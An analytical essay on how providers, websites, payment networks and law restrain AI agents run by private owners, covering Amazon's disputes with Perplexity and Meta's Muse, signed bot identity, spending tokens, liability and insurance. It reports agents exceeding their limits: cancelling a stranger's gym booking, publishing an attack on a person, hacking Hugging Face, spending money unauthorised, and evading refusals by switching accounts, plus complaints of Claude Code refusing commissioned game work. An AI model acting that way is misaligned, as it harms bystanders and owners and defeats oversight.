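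Providers also refuse work because of its purpose. In *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), a Russian-language news report, a doctoral student in Hong Kong says he used Claude to automate his research. An open model generated training examples for another AI, while Claude submitted the jobs and analysed the results. He claims that Anthropic's safety system treated this as training a competitor, ended his sessions and moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5. Anthropic had not commented, so his account is the only source. If it is accurate, Anthropic can recognise and stop a particular kind of automated work, though in this case it did so to protect its commercial position rather than to stop a careless owner.

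Developers have also complained about refusals to work on games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claim that the agent turns down even work a client has commissioned. They say a developer with a legitimate contract can explain it to the model, but there is no exemption.

Closing an account may not keep its owner out, because the owner may be able to get another. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* describes resellers who supplied Chinese AI companies with access to Claude through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place. Other sellers use other people's accounts. According to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced hijacked accounts to services that pool stolen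 logins and sell access to AI models far below the normal price.

After a user logs in, the browser stores a cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Malware on the user's computer copies the cookie, and the thief's requests then appear to come from the victim, with no need for a password or a second login code. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it had linked to the thefts. But if the malware is still on the computer, the thief gets a new cookie the next time the user logs in.

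In the gatekeeping formula, each extra account works like an extra firm, because it gives the agent another chance to get past the same step. A provider that is good at closing accounts but lets anyone with an email address open a new one will only delay the agent briefly. Identity checks at sign-up would make replacement accounts harder to get, but would not help against stolen ones.

### Proving who runs an agent

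Websites have long relied on automated visitors to identify themselves. A browser or bot sends a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software, but anyone can fake it. Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt to ask certain bots to stay away or to keep out of parts of the site, but bots can ignore the request.

PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon used its robots.txt file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In November it added ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). These rules affect only bots that identify themselves and obey the file, not bots that pretend to be a person's browser. A site that refuses every agent that identifies itself therefore gives developers a reason not to identify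 theirs.

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace the user-agent string with a signature nobody can forge. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, which uses a pair of linked cryptographic keys. *Web Bot Auth*, an online glossary entry, explains the procedure. The agent's operator keeps one key secret and publishes the other at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature, which only the holder of the secret key could have made.

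An agent's cryptographic signature identifies its operator, which for ChatGPT's agent is OpenAI, but it doesn't identify the person who gave the agent its task or limit what the agent may do. A hobbyist can create a pair of keys in seconds, and the signature would prove only that the same hobbyist had returned. Websites could still use signatures to record which operators cause trouble. They could also accept only operators they know, but they couldn't be sure whether an unsigned visitor was a person, an old program or an agent whose operator didn't want it recognised.

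Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, and Major works for Google. According to natielimelech-en.pages.dev's *web-bot-auth*, a practitioner's guide, OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and Google is experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, the hosting company Vercel and Amazon's cloud business can check these signatures. The working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, but Meunier and Major's document was still a draft in September. Several of the biggest companies can therefore already use the method with each other, but most websites and nearly all home-made agents do not have to use it.

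### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known dispute about refusing an agent is between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this once the assistant started shopping there. Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string showing when the assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity refused, arguing that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

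Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for concealing when Comet, its AI assistant, was shopping for a real person. In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily banned the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that an agent might break the law by entering an account against the website operator's wishes, even with the account holder's permission. Appeal judges suspended the ban while they considered it.

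On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned it. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, based the decision on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and is the only part of the system that contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either law.

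Smith also reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser. He limited the ruling to these laws and these facts, so Perplexity might still be liable in other ways, and Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* concludes that platforms may now have to depend on such terms and on technical barriers.

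The court's reasoning seems to fit a hobbyist's agent even better than it fits Comet. If OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and uses the owner's browser and password, the owner is plainly the person accessing the shop. But the reasoning would not cover an agent that used its owner's login to reach a stranger's data, as the gym agent did, because the court was considering customers who used their own accounts.

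Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

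Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. In *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December that the judge's latest ruling dismissed part of the lawsuit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads. The ruling means only that those claims are strong enough to argue in court. More than a year after Amazon sued, no court has made a final decision on whether a shop can use the law to block an agent acting with a customer's permission.

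Platforms can also sue the firms that help others get around their barriers. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that a New York judge let most of Reddit's case proceed against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that allegedly collected data from Reddit for Perplexity. Having legitimate customers did not excuse Oxylabs. Such lawsuits could reduce the number of firms willing to help an agent get past a refusal, but they take years and require a defendant who can be identified and located.

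### Refusing without a court

Amazon acted much faster against Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse can check email, manage a calendar, book restaurants and shop. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to shop there got a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking rules they had agreed to.

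Amazon's complaint about Muse resembled its complaint about Comet. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, Constantin reports. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Meta has Muse ask the user before sensitive actions and runs a second agent, Sentinel, to approve anything Muse sends online. Amazon was therefore refusing an agent with more supervision than many hobbyists give theirs.

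Amazon blocked Muse even though the agent allegedly did not identify itself, which suggests that detection can work against a popular product. Every copy of Muse runs in a virtual machine, so the copies probably share recognisable internet addresses and patterns of behaviour. One person's OpenClaw, using an ordinary browser on a home connection, is much harder for a website to notice. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people had set up Muse by October. That many users made Muse worth the effort of blocking, but few companies would spend that effort on one person's agent.

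Amazon's refusal protects Amazon from Muse, but Muse's users can still shop elsewhere. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* notes that Muse connects directly to services such as Ticketmaster and Shopify, whose software runs a very large number of online shops. Someone who sends Muse to buy headphones can therefore still get a pair from another shop.

### Payment limits that someone else enforces

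Payment firms have started to build limits into the payment itself. Visa and Mastercard use tokens, substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, the network registers an agent and issues a token that ties the customer's card to that agent and to the spending the customer has allowed. Visa has a similar system, and its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, adds a signature like the one in Web Bot Auth so a shop can check that Visa has approved the agent before accepting an order.

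Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, relies on mandates, which are instructions that the customer signs cryptographically. A customer who is present signs the exact contents and price of the basket. A customer who will be absent when the agent shops signs conditions in advance, such as headphones for under $100 by Friday. The shop and the payment firms can then check the order against those conditions. The signed record may also help settle later disputes about what the customer authorised.

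OpenAI and the payment company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. The seller receives a token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller can still reject the order. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe enforce the principle of least privilege for the owner, who only has to choose the limit. If an agent with a $100 token for one shop is confused or hijacked, it still cannot spend $5,000 at another.

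The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, requires much less identification. When an agent requests something that costs money, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and sends the request again. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The agent doesn't need a card, a bank or an account with the seller.

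| Scheme | Who it identifies | What limit it enforces | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator | None | Some large AI and web companies, still a draft standard |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | An approved agent and the cardholder | The amount and conditions attached to the token | Open to card customers through participating banks, agents and shops |
| AP2 | The customer who signs the mandate | The basket or conditions the customer signed | Over 60 companies backed it at launch in 2025 |
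| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | The buyer, through the payment provider | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry time | Began with purchases in ChatGPT, which OpenAI scaled back in March 2026 |
| x402 | A wallet address | The money in the wallet, plus any limit in the owner's software | Mostly small payments for data and online services |

These schemes handle at most a small share of shopping, because few people let agents buy things. Herrera reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made the same point about outside shopping agents in October 2026. He had an interest in playing them down, but The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) also found that consumers mostly used bots to research products. A company's support for a scheme, or a bank's decision to switch it on for its customers, is therefore weak evidence that people use it.

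An agent that pays through x402 still faces some gatekeepers. Its owner usually has to buy the stablecoins from an exchange that checks customers' identities, and the issuer of a stablecoin such as USDC can freeze a wallet. But the exchange sees only the purchase of the coins, and the issuer generally acts after someone reports a problem. If other agents or their owners pay the agent in stablecoins, it may never need the exchange.

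The larger gap is that every agent payment scheme is voluntary. An owner can skip the tokens and mandates and type an ordinary card number into the agent's browser. The payment then looks to the bank like any other online purchase by that customer. The boldest owners have the least reason to want a $100 spending limit, so careful owners will probably adopt one first. Card networks could change this by refusing agent payments that lack a token, but they would first have to know which payments came from agents.

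### An agent that looks like its owner

The same difficulty appears at almost every step. A password proves that someone knows it, a cookie that someone logged in, and a one-time code that someone can read the owner's messages. An agent with access to the owner's browser and email passes all three tests. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* explains that Comet stores users' logins on their own computers and uses them to shop, so Amazon sees a known customer at a familiar address.

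A bank that has known a customer for 20 years may approve an unusual transfer because the customer has always been reliable. If the customer's agent requested the transfer, the bank is judging the agent by the customer's record. An agent that uses its owner's identity therefore starts with the owner's full reputation and skips the staged trials that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Stricter identity checks do not necessarily help. If a bank asks for a photograph of the owner's face, a willing owner can take one and then let the agent continue. The check can still catch a thief, who doesn't have the owner's help. A bank can do more by limiting what any customer can do quickly, for example by delaying large payments to new recipients. Such limits work whether a person or an agent gave the order, as do the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

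### Gatekeepers with something to sell

Gatekeepers are businesses, and most earn more when they let an agent through. Model providers sell computing by the request, hosts rent out servers, and card networks take a fee on each purchase. They refuse customers that cost them more than they bring in. This can encourage caution. Banks and shops, for example, often have to absorb the loss from a fraudulent card purchase, so they spend heavily on detecting fraud. But a company that hosts an agent's blog loses little if the agent insults a stranger. MJ Rathbun's owner had accounts with several gatekeepers, and none of them stopped the attack on Scott Shambaugh before it appeared.

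Amazon's reasons for refusing agents are partly commercial. As Herrera reports, its advertising brings in $68.6 billion a year, and an agent can go straight to a product without looking at the ads. Perplexity made the same point during the lawsuit, joking that agents have no eyeballs, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* notes that Amazon also argued it has to filter out automated visits before it charges advertisers.

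Amazon has also given security reasons, and prompt injection is a real danger for any agent that reads web pages. But Smith found Amazon's evidence limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. The company also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other shops. Amazon says this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, but it wants other companies' agents to stay off its site unless Amazon has opted in.

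By late November 2026 Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to the block, and Herrera reports that the talks covered search results and advertising. Jassy said outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". If a payment or a share of advertising revenue can settle the dispute, Amazon's refusal will have done little to make agents safer. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* predicts that Amazon will eventually have to open up because other retailers are already forming partnerships with AI companies.

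Refusing an agent for commercial reasons still limits its power while the refusal lasts. But such refusals most affect well-known agents that compete with the business refusing them, and these tend to come from companies with safety staff, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Businesses have little commercial reason to block a careless hobbyist's agent, because it takes no noticeable revenue from anyone.

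### What strict gates cost other users

Gatekeepers who refuse more agents also refuse more people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a provider has a million agent users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and its filter blocks 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the rest. It blocks 90 dangerous users and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless users for each dangerous one. Small error rates also compound when a purchase has to pass several gatekeepers. If four gatekeepers each independently refuse 5% of legitimate agents, only 81% get past all four at the first attempt.

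People who build their work around an agent have the most to lose from a mistake. Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch report describes a British consultant who used Claude in almost every part of his business, including to move orders from emails into an accounting system. In August 2026 he noticed that someone else was using up his allowance. Anthropic found that a stranger had taken over his session, temporarily suspended his account and refunded £44.49. The suspension protected him from the intruder but also interrupted his work for clients.

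An AppleInsider.ru writer lost his Anthropic account on 1 October for "unusual activity" that the company did not explain. He had connected from Finland and paid with his own Uzbek card, and both countries are on Anthropic's list of supported places. He appealed, and within three days the company told him that its decision was final. Only his side is public. Explaining exactly what triggered a ban would help real offenders avoid the next one, but an innocent user can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was.

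Coordination would make such mistakes more serious. A shared list of banned agents is effective in the calculation because a banned agent can't go to another firm, but neither can a person listed by mistake. An agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers could also break competition law. When gatekeepers decide separately, anyone they refuse can try elsewhere, whether or not the refusal was a mistake. Wrongly refused users may not try as hard, though. Someone buying headphones will often give up after a refusal or two, while an unsupervised agent with an open-ended goal can spend all night looking for a firm that accepts it.

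## Liability and law when the deployer is a private person

If no business refuses an agent and it does damage, the victim can still try to make the agent's owner pay. The prospect of liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, should make owners more careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restraint from delegators who bear the losses their agents cause, and liability makes delegators bear losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. But a court cannot collect more than a person has, so liability restrains private owners much less than large companies.

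### What a precaution is worth to someone with $50,000

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to strangers, and precautions costing $20,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precautions reduce the expected harm by $100,000 a year (1% of $10 million), five times their cost. A firm that can pay the full $10 million also saves $100,000 a year on average, so it has good reason to take them. An owner with $50,000 can lose only that, so the same precautions save them an average of $500 a year (1% of $50,000).

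According to Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care and take up risky activities too readily. Without precautions, the agent in the example costs strangers an average of $200,000 a year but its owner only $1,000, so an owner who gets $1,500 worth of enjoyment from it will keep it running.

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. If the $20,000 precautions meet that standard, an owner who takes them avoids the whole 2% risk of having to pay. The precautions are then worth twice as much to that owner as under strict liability.

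| Owner's assets | Value of the precautions under strict liability | Value under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $200,000 |

The precautions become worth their cost to an owner with $1 million in assets under negligence and $2 million under strict liability. Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort but doesn't reduce the owner's savings. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Under either rule, the owner with $50,000 has no reason to spend $20,000 on precautions.

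Many useful precautions for an AI agent are much cheaper than that. Setting a spending limit or giving the agent its own restricted login may take an hour, and a saving of $500 is enough to justify an hour's work. So liability can still encourage basic care, as long as owners expect victims to find them. If only one victim in ten could identify the owner and win in court, the saving would fall to $50. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant" problem from that of the defendant who can't pay in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. MJ Rathbun's owner stayed anonymous, so Scott Shambaugh could not have collected damages without first identifying the owner, however wealthy the owner was.

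### Whom the new AI laws cover

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "deployer" of an AI system. *Article 3* of the Act defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". *Recital 13* repeats this exception even though it acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

The exception depends on what the owner is doing, regardless of how rich or careful they are. A freelancer who runs an agent for clients is a deployer, while someone who lets the same agent manage a private inbox is not. An owner who tells an agent to earn money at night is harder to classify, because the definition sets no income threshold at which a hobby becomes professional. A hobbyist might also count as a "provider", which includes people who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name,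 even free of charge. A person who only runs someone else's agent for private purposes has neither role, but national laws on negligence and crime still apply to them.

Two American state laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 focus on the companies that train the most powerful models. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A pre-enactment version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including a yearly independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the same definitions and notes that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold,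 though analysts expect over 200 to do so by 2030.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act gives victims no right to sue, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties from large developers that break its rules. The Act also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services act against "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a filed disclosure statement. However, it does not define "large frontier model", and only large developers must file. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also concludes that the Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

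Both states' laws define catastrophic risk to include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its user's control, if this could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The laws make the company that trained the model responsible for preventing this, and place no duty on the person who left it unsupervised.

A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, would explicitly cover private people. It defines a deployer as any natural person or legal entity that operates or controls an AI system, with no mention of professional use. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, what appears to be the same bill would require owners to put safety first and bar any AI system from being legally responsible for its actions. A House committee backed the bill by ten votes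 to none in February 2026.

### Negligence and contract

Negligence law already applies to private owners and does not need to mention AI to do so. A victim has to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful about civil claims. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

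An owner is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. Since January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a Californian law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system, and not the people behind it, caused the harm. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The law firm Jones Walker infers from such developments that an agent's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defence.

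These rules do not settle how closely a reasonable person would supervise an agent. Courts often consider what other people in the same position do. Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission request, so an owner could argue that approving without reading is normal. A court might find that practice careless, but if it accepts the argument, the common habit of supervising agents loosely also lowers the legal standard.

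A negligence suit is also a poor remedy for small losses. When Andrew Bird's agent cancelled another gym member's reservation, that member lost a place in one class, which is worth far less than a lawsuit costs. If an agent does a little harm to each of a thousand strangers, none of them may sue. Liability therefore works best when an agent does enough harm to justify a lawsuit but no more than its owner can pay for.

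Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. A gym can cancel the membership of someone whose agent breaks its booking rules, and a model provider can close that person's account, but Shambaugh had no contract with the stranger whose agent attacked him. Contracts can also shift losses towards the delegator. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one major provider's commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Similar terms for private users would do little for a provider facing a $10 million claim, because an owner with $50,000 could repay only that much.

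Sometimes an agent harms its own owner. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's Operator agent spent a user's money without authorisation. Owners have a strong reason to prevent such mistakes whether or not any law applies.

### The intent that Morris had

Criminal law can deter people who have no savings, because they can still be imprisoned. Shavell includes it among his remedies for that reason, though he notes that punishment burdens society. In the United States, the leading precedent on intent and self-spreading programs comes from the prosecution of Robert Tappan Morris, whose worm disrupted the early internet.

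Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he tried to make the worm hard to notice. According to the Second Circuit appeals court's decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have stopped it by programming their machines to answer yes, so Morris had it copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. He underestimated how often the worm would make this check, and the extra copies crashed machines. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

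At the time, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he also intended the losses. The court disagreed because Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 version of the law, but in 1986 put "intentionally" only before the access. Prosecutors therefore only had to prove that Morris meant to enter other people's computers without authorisation, which he did. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, as the later decision *U.S. v. Sablan* notes.

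Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had used flaws in mail and user-information programs to enter computers where he had no account. By the same reasoning, an owner's valid login to one service would not excuse a deliberate break-in to another.

### When the agent chose to break in

Unlike Morris, who intended the access but not the damage, a careless owner of an AI agent may have intended neither. The Second Circuit explained that Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A later text of the law, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, still includes an offence that requires someone to access a computer "intentionally". At the Senate hearing, Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written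 for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws in some cases.

How much *Morris* helps a prosecutor therefore depends on what the owner told the agent to do and what the owner knew. If the owner orders the agent to copy itself onto strangers' computers, the precedent fits well, even if far more machines fail than the owner expected. If the owner asks only for money and the agent breaks into a shop's computer systems to get it, the owner has not obviously intended that access. A prosecutor would have a better case if the owner saw what the agent had done and told it to continue.

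Bird's request falls between these examples. He asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waiting list, but he did not tell it to cancel anyone's reservation. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity treated the user of an agent as the person accessing the website. Under that reasoning, the agent's access might count as Bird's own, but a prosecutor would still have to show that he intended it.

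An owner who reads the agent's records and lets it continue after a break-in creates evidence of intent, which gives owners an incentive not to read them. American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but many owners fail to check out of carelessness rather than deliberate avoidance.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would close part of this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. It would also cover developers who know, or have reason to know, that their agents can hack and fail to take reasonable precautions. Both groups could face criminal and civil liability,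 according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

The bill's reach depends on whether the recklessness that counts is the agent's or the user's. MeriTalk's summary applies the word to the agent, which has no state of mind of the kind courts are used to judging. But Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, says users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. By that definition, the bill would cover an owner who had read about agents breaking into companies and left one unsupervised anyway, but it might miss an owner who never thought about the danger.

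### Insurance, as for cars

Compulsory insurance is the most direct answer to the problem of the owner who can't pay. Shavell points out that most American states require it for cars. It pays victims and makes drivers face the cost of driving. For example, a parent whose premium would rise once a teenager starts driving may decide to make the teenager wait a year.

Suppose the owner in the first example had to insure against the full $10 million. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $200,000 a year without the precautions and $100,000 with them. The owner would have a strong reason to spend $20,000 on the precautions. But even the lower premium is twice what they own, so they would have to stop running the agent. Shavell would consider this the right result unless the agent were worth at least $120,000 a year to the owner, the combined cost of the premium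 and precautions.

Most personal agents are presumably far less dangerous. If the annual chance of a $10 million accident were one in a million, the premium would be $10 a year, and a million owners would together pay for one such accident. The objection would then be about administrative costs. If selling and checking each policy cost $30, harmless users would pay three times as much for administration as for insurance.

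The insurer also has to observe how careful the owner is. Shavell's model predicts that if the insurer charges everyone the same, insured people will take no care, because they no longer stand to lose even their own savings. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that such requirements can keep people with few assets out of an activity.

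Car insurers can check a driver's age, vehicle and accident record, but an insurer can't rely on inspecting an agent's settings, because the owner can switch on bypass mode a minute later. Insurers could rely instead on limits that someone else enforces, such as a payment token that works only up to $100. They would learn little from an owner's promise to read approval requests, since Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

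Some drivers illegally go without insurance, even though cars have number plates and police can stop them. States have responded by requiring people to insure themselves against uninsured drivers, and New York and New Jersey set up funds for victims who have no other source of compensation. Model providers could finance a similar fund for people harmed by AI agents, though it would not make reckless owners more careful.

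### Registering the agent

Registration addresses the problem of owners who can't be found, and Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act includes elements of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a June summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) proposes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keep a registry of trusted agents and be able to act quickly against products that break consumers' trust. According to CyberScoop, providers would also have to link each agent to the identity of the person operating it, and independent bodies would check the companies that sell agents.

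This would identify the owner, which a Web Bot Auth signature does not do. But the bill is largely about getting trusted agents onto large online platforms, so it mainly affects companies that want that access. Unlike a car without a number plate, a home-made agent using its owner's browser and password is hard to spot because it looks like the owner. The people easiest to register would be customers of well-known products, who already have an account with a company that can identify them.

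Registration also doesn't increase the amount an owner can pay. Even if it raised a victim's chance of finding the owner from 10% to 100%, the precautions in the first example would be worth only $500 to the owner, up from $50, and they would cost $20,000.

### Making suppliers pay

Shavell's other remedy is to make someone with more money liable as well. This reduces risk if that party can influence what the injurer does. A company that runs a closed model meets both conditions, because it can pay many claims and can monitor or refuse requests. It now has little commercial reason to turn away a careless hobbyist, but it would have one if it had to pay for the harm its customers' agents did.

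Several bills would make it easier to sue AI developers. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would do this for third parties, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, says the AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system sue its maker as they would the maker of any other product. Ohm went further at the Senate hearing and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

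The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms if the developer had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A victim could then receive almost no compensation if the agent's owner had few assets.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because developers lose control of them after publishing them. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable for injuries however much care they took, and it counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer. Volunteers often fine-tune models by training them on further data, then share the results for free. Such a volunteer may own no more than the careless user does, so a lawsuit would not compensate the victim of a large accident,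 though the threat of a lawsuit might still persuade the volunteer to stop publishing.

Missouri's bill avoids this because its definition of a developer excludes the makers of systems released free of charge under an approved open-source licence. That protects volunteers, but it would also protect a wealthy company that gave its model away on those terms. Someone harmed by an agent built on that model could then recover only what the agent's owner had, which in the first example is $50,000 towards $10 million of harm.

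## Whether competition loosens or tightens autonomy norms

An owner who would pay for only a small part of the harm an agent does has little reason to be careful, and competition can weaken that reason further. Suppose two small firms build websites for the same kind of customer. One lets its coding agent work through the night without asking for approval and delivers sites in half the time. The other loses orders until it does the same. If enough firms work this way, the company that sells the agent may change the default setting so that everyone's agent asks less often. That would loosen the autonomy norm even for customers who never decided to take more risk.

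A bold firm can also lose business. If its agent deletes a customer's orders, that customer may leave for the careful firm. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on who bears the losses from mistakes.

### Two firms, two choices

Suppose each firm can be cautious or bold, and earns the following:

| | Rival is cautious | Rival is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious firm earns | 3 | 1 |
| Bold firm earns | 4 | 2 |

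The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by being bold, whatever its rival does, so both become bold and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had stayed cautious.

These profits leave out harm to other people. Suppose a bold firm also does 2 units of harm and has to pay for it. Its profit falls to 2 against a cautious rival and 0 against a bold one. A cautious firm would earn 3 and 1 against the same rivals, so caution is more profitable in both cases.

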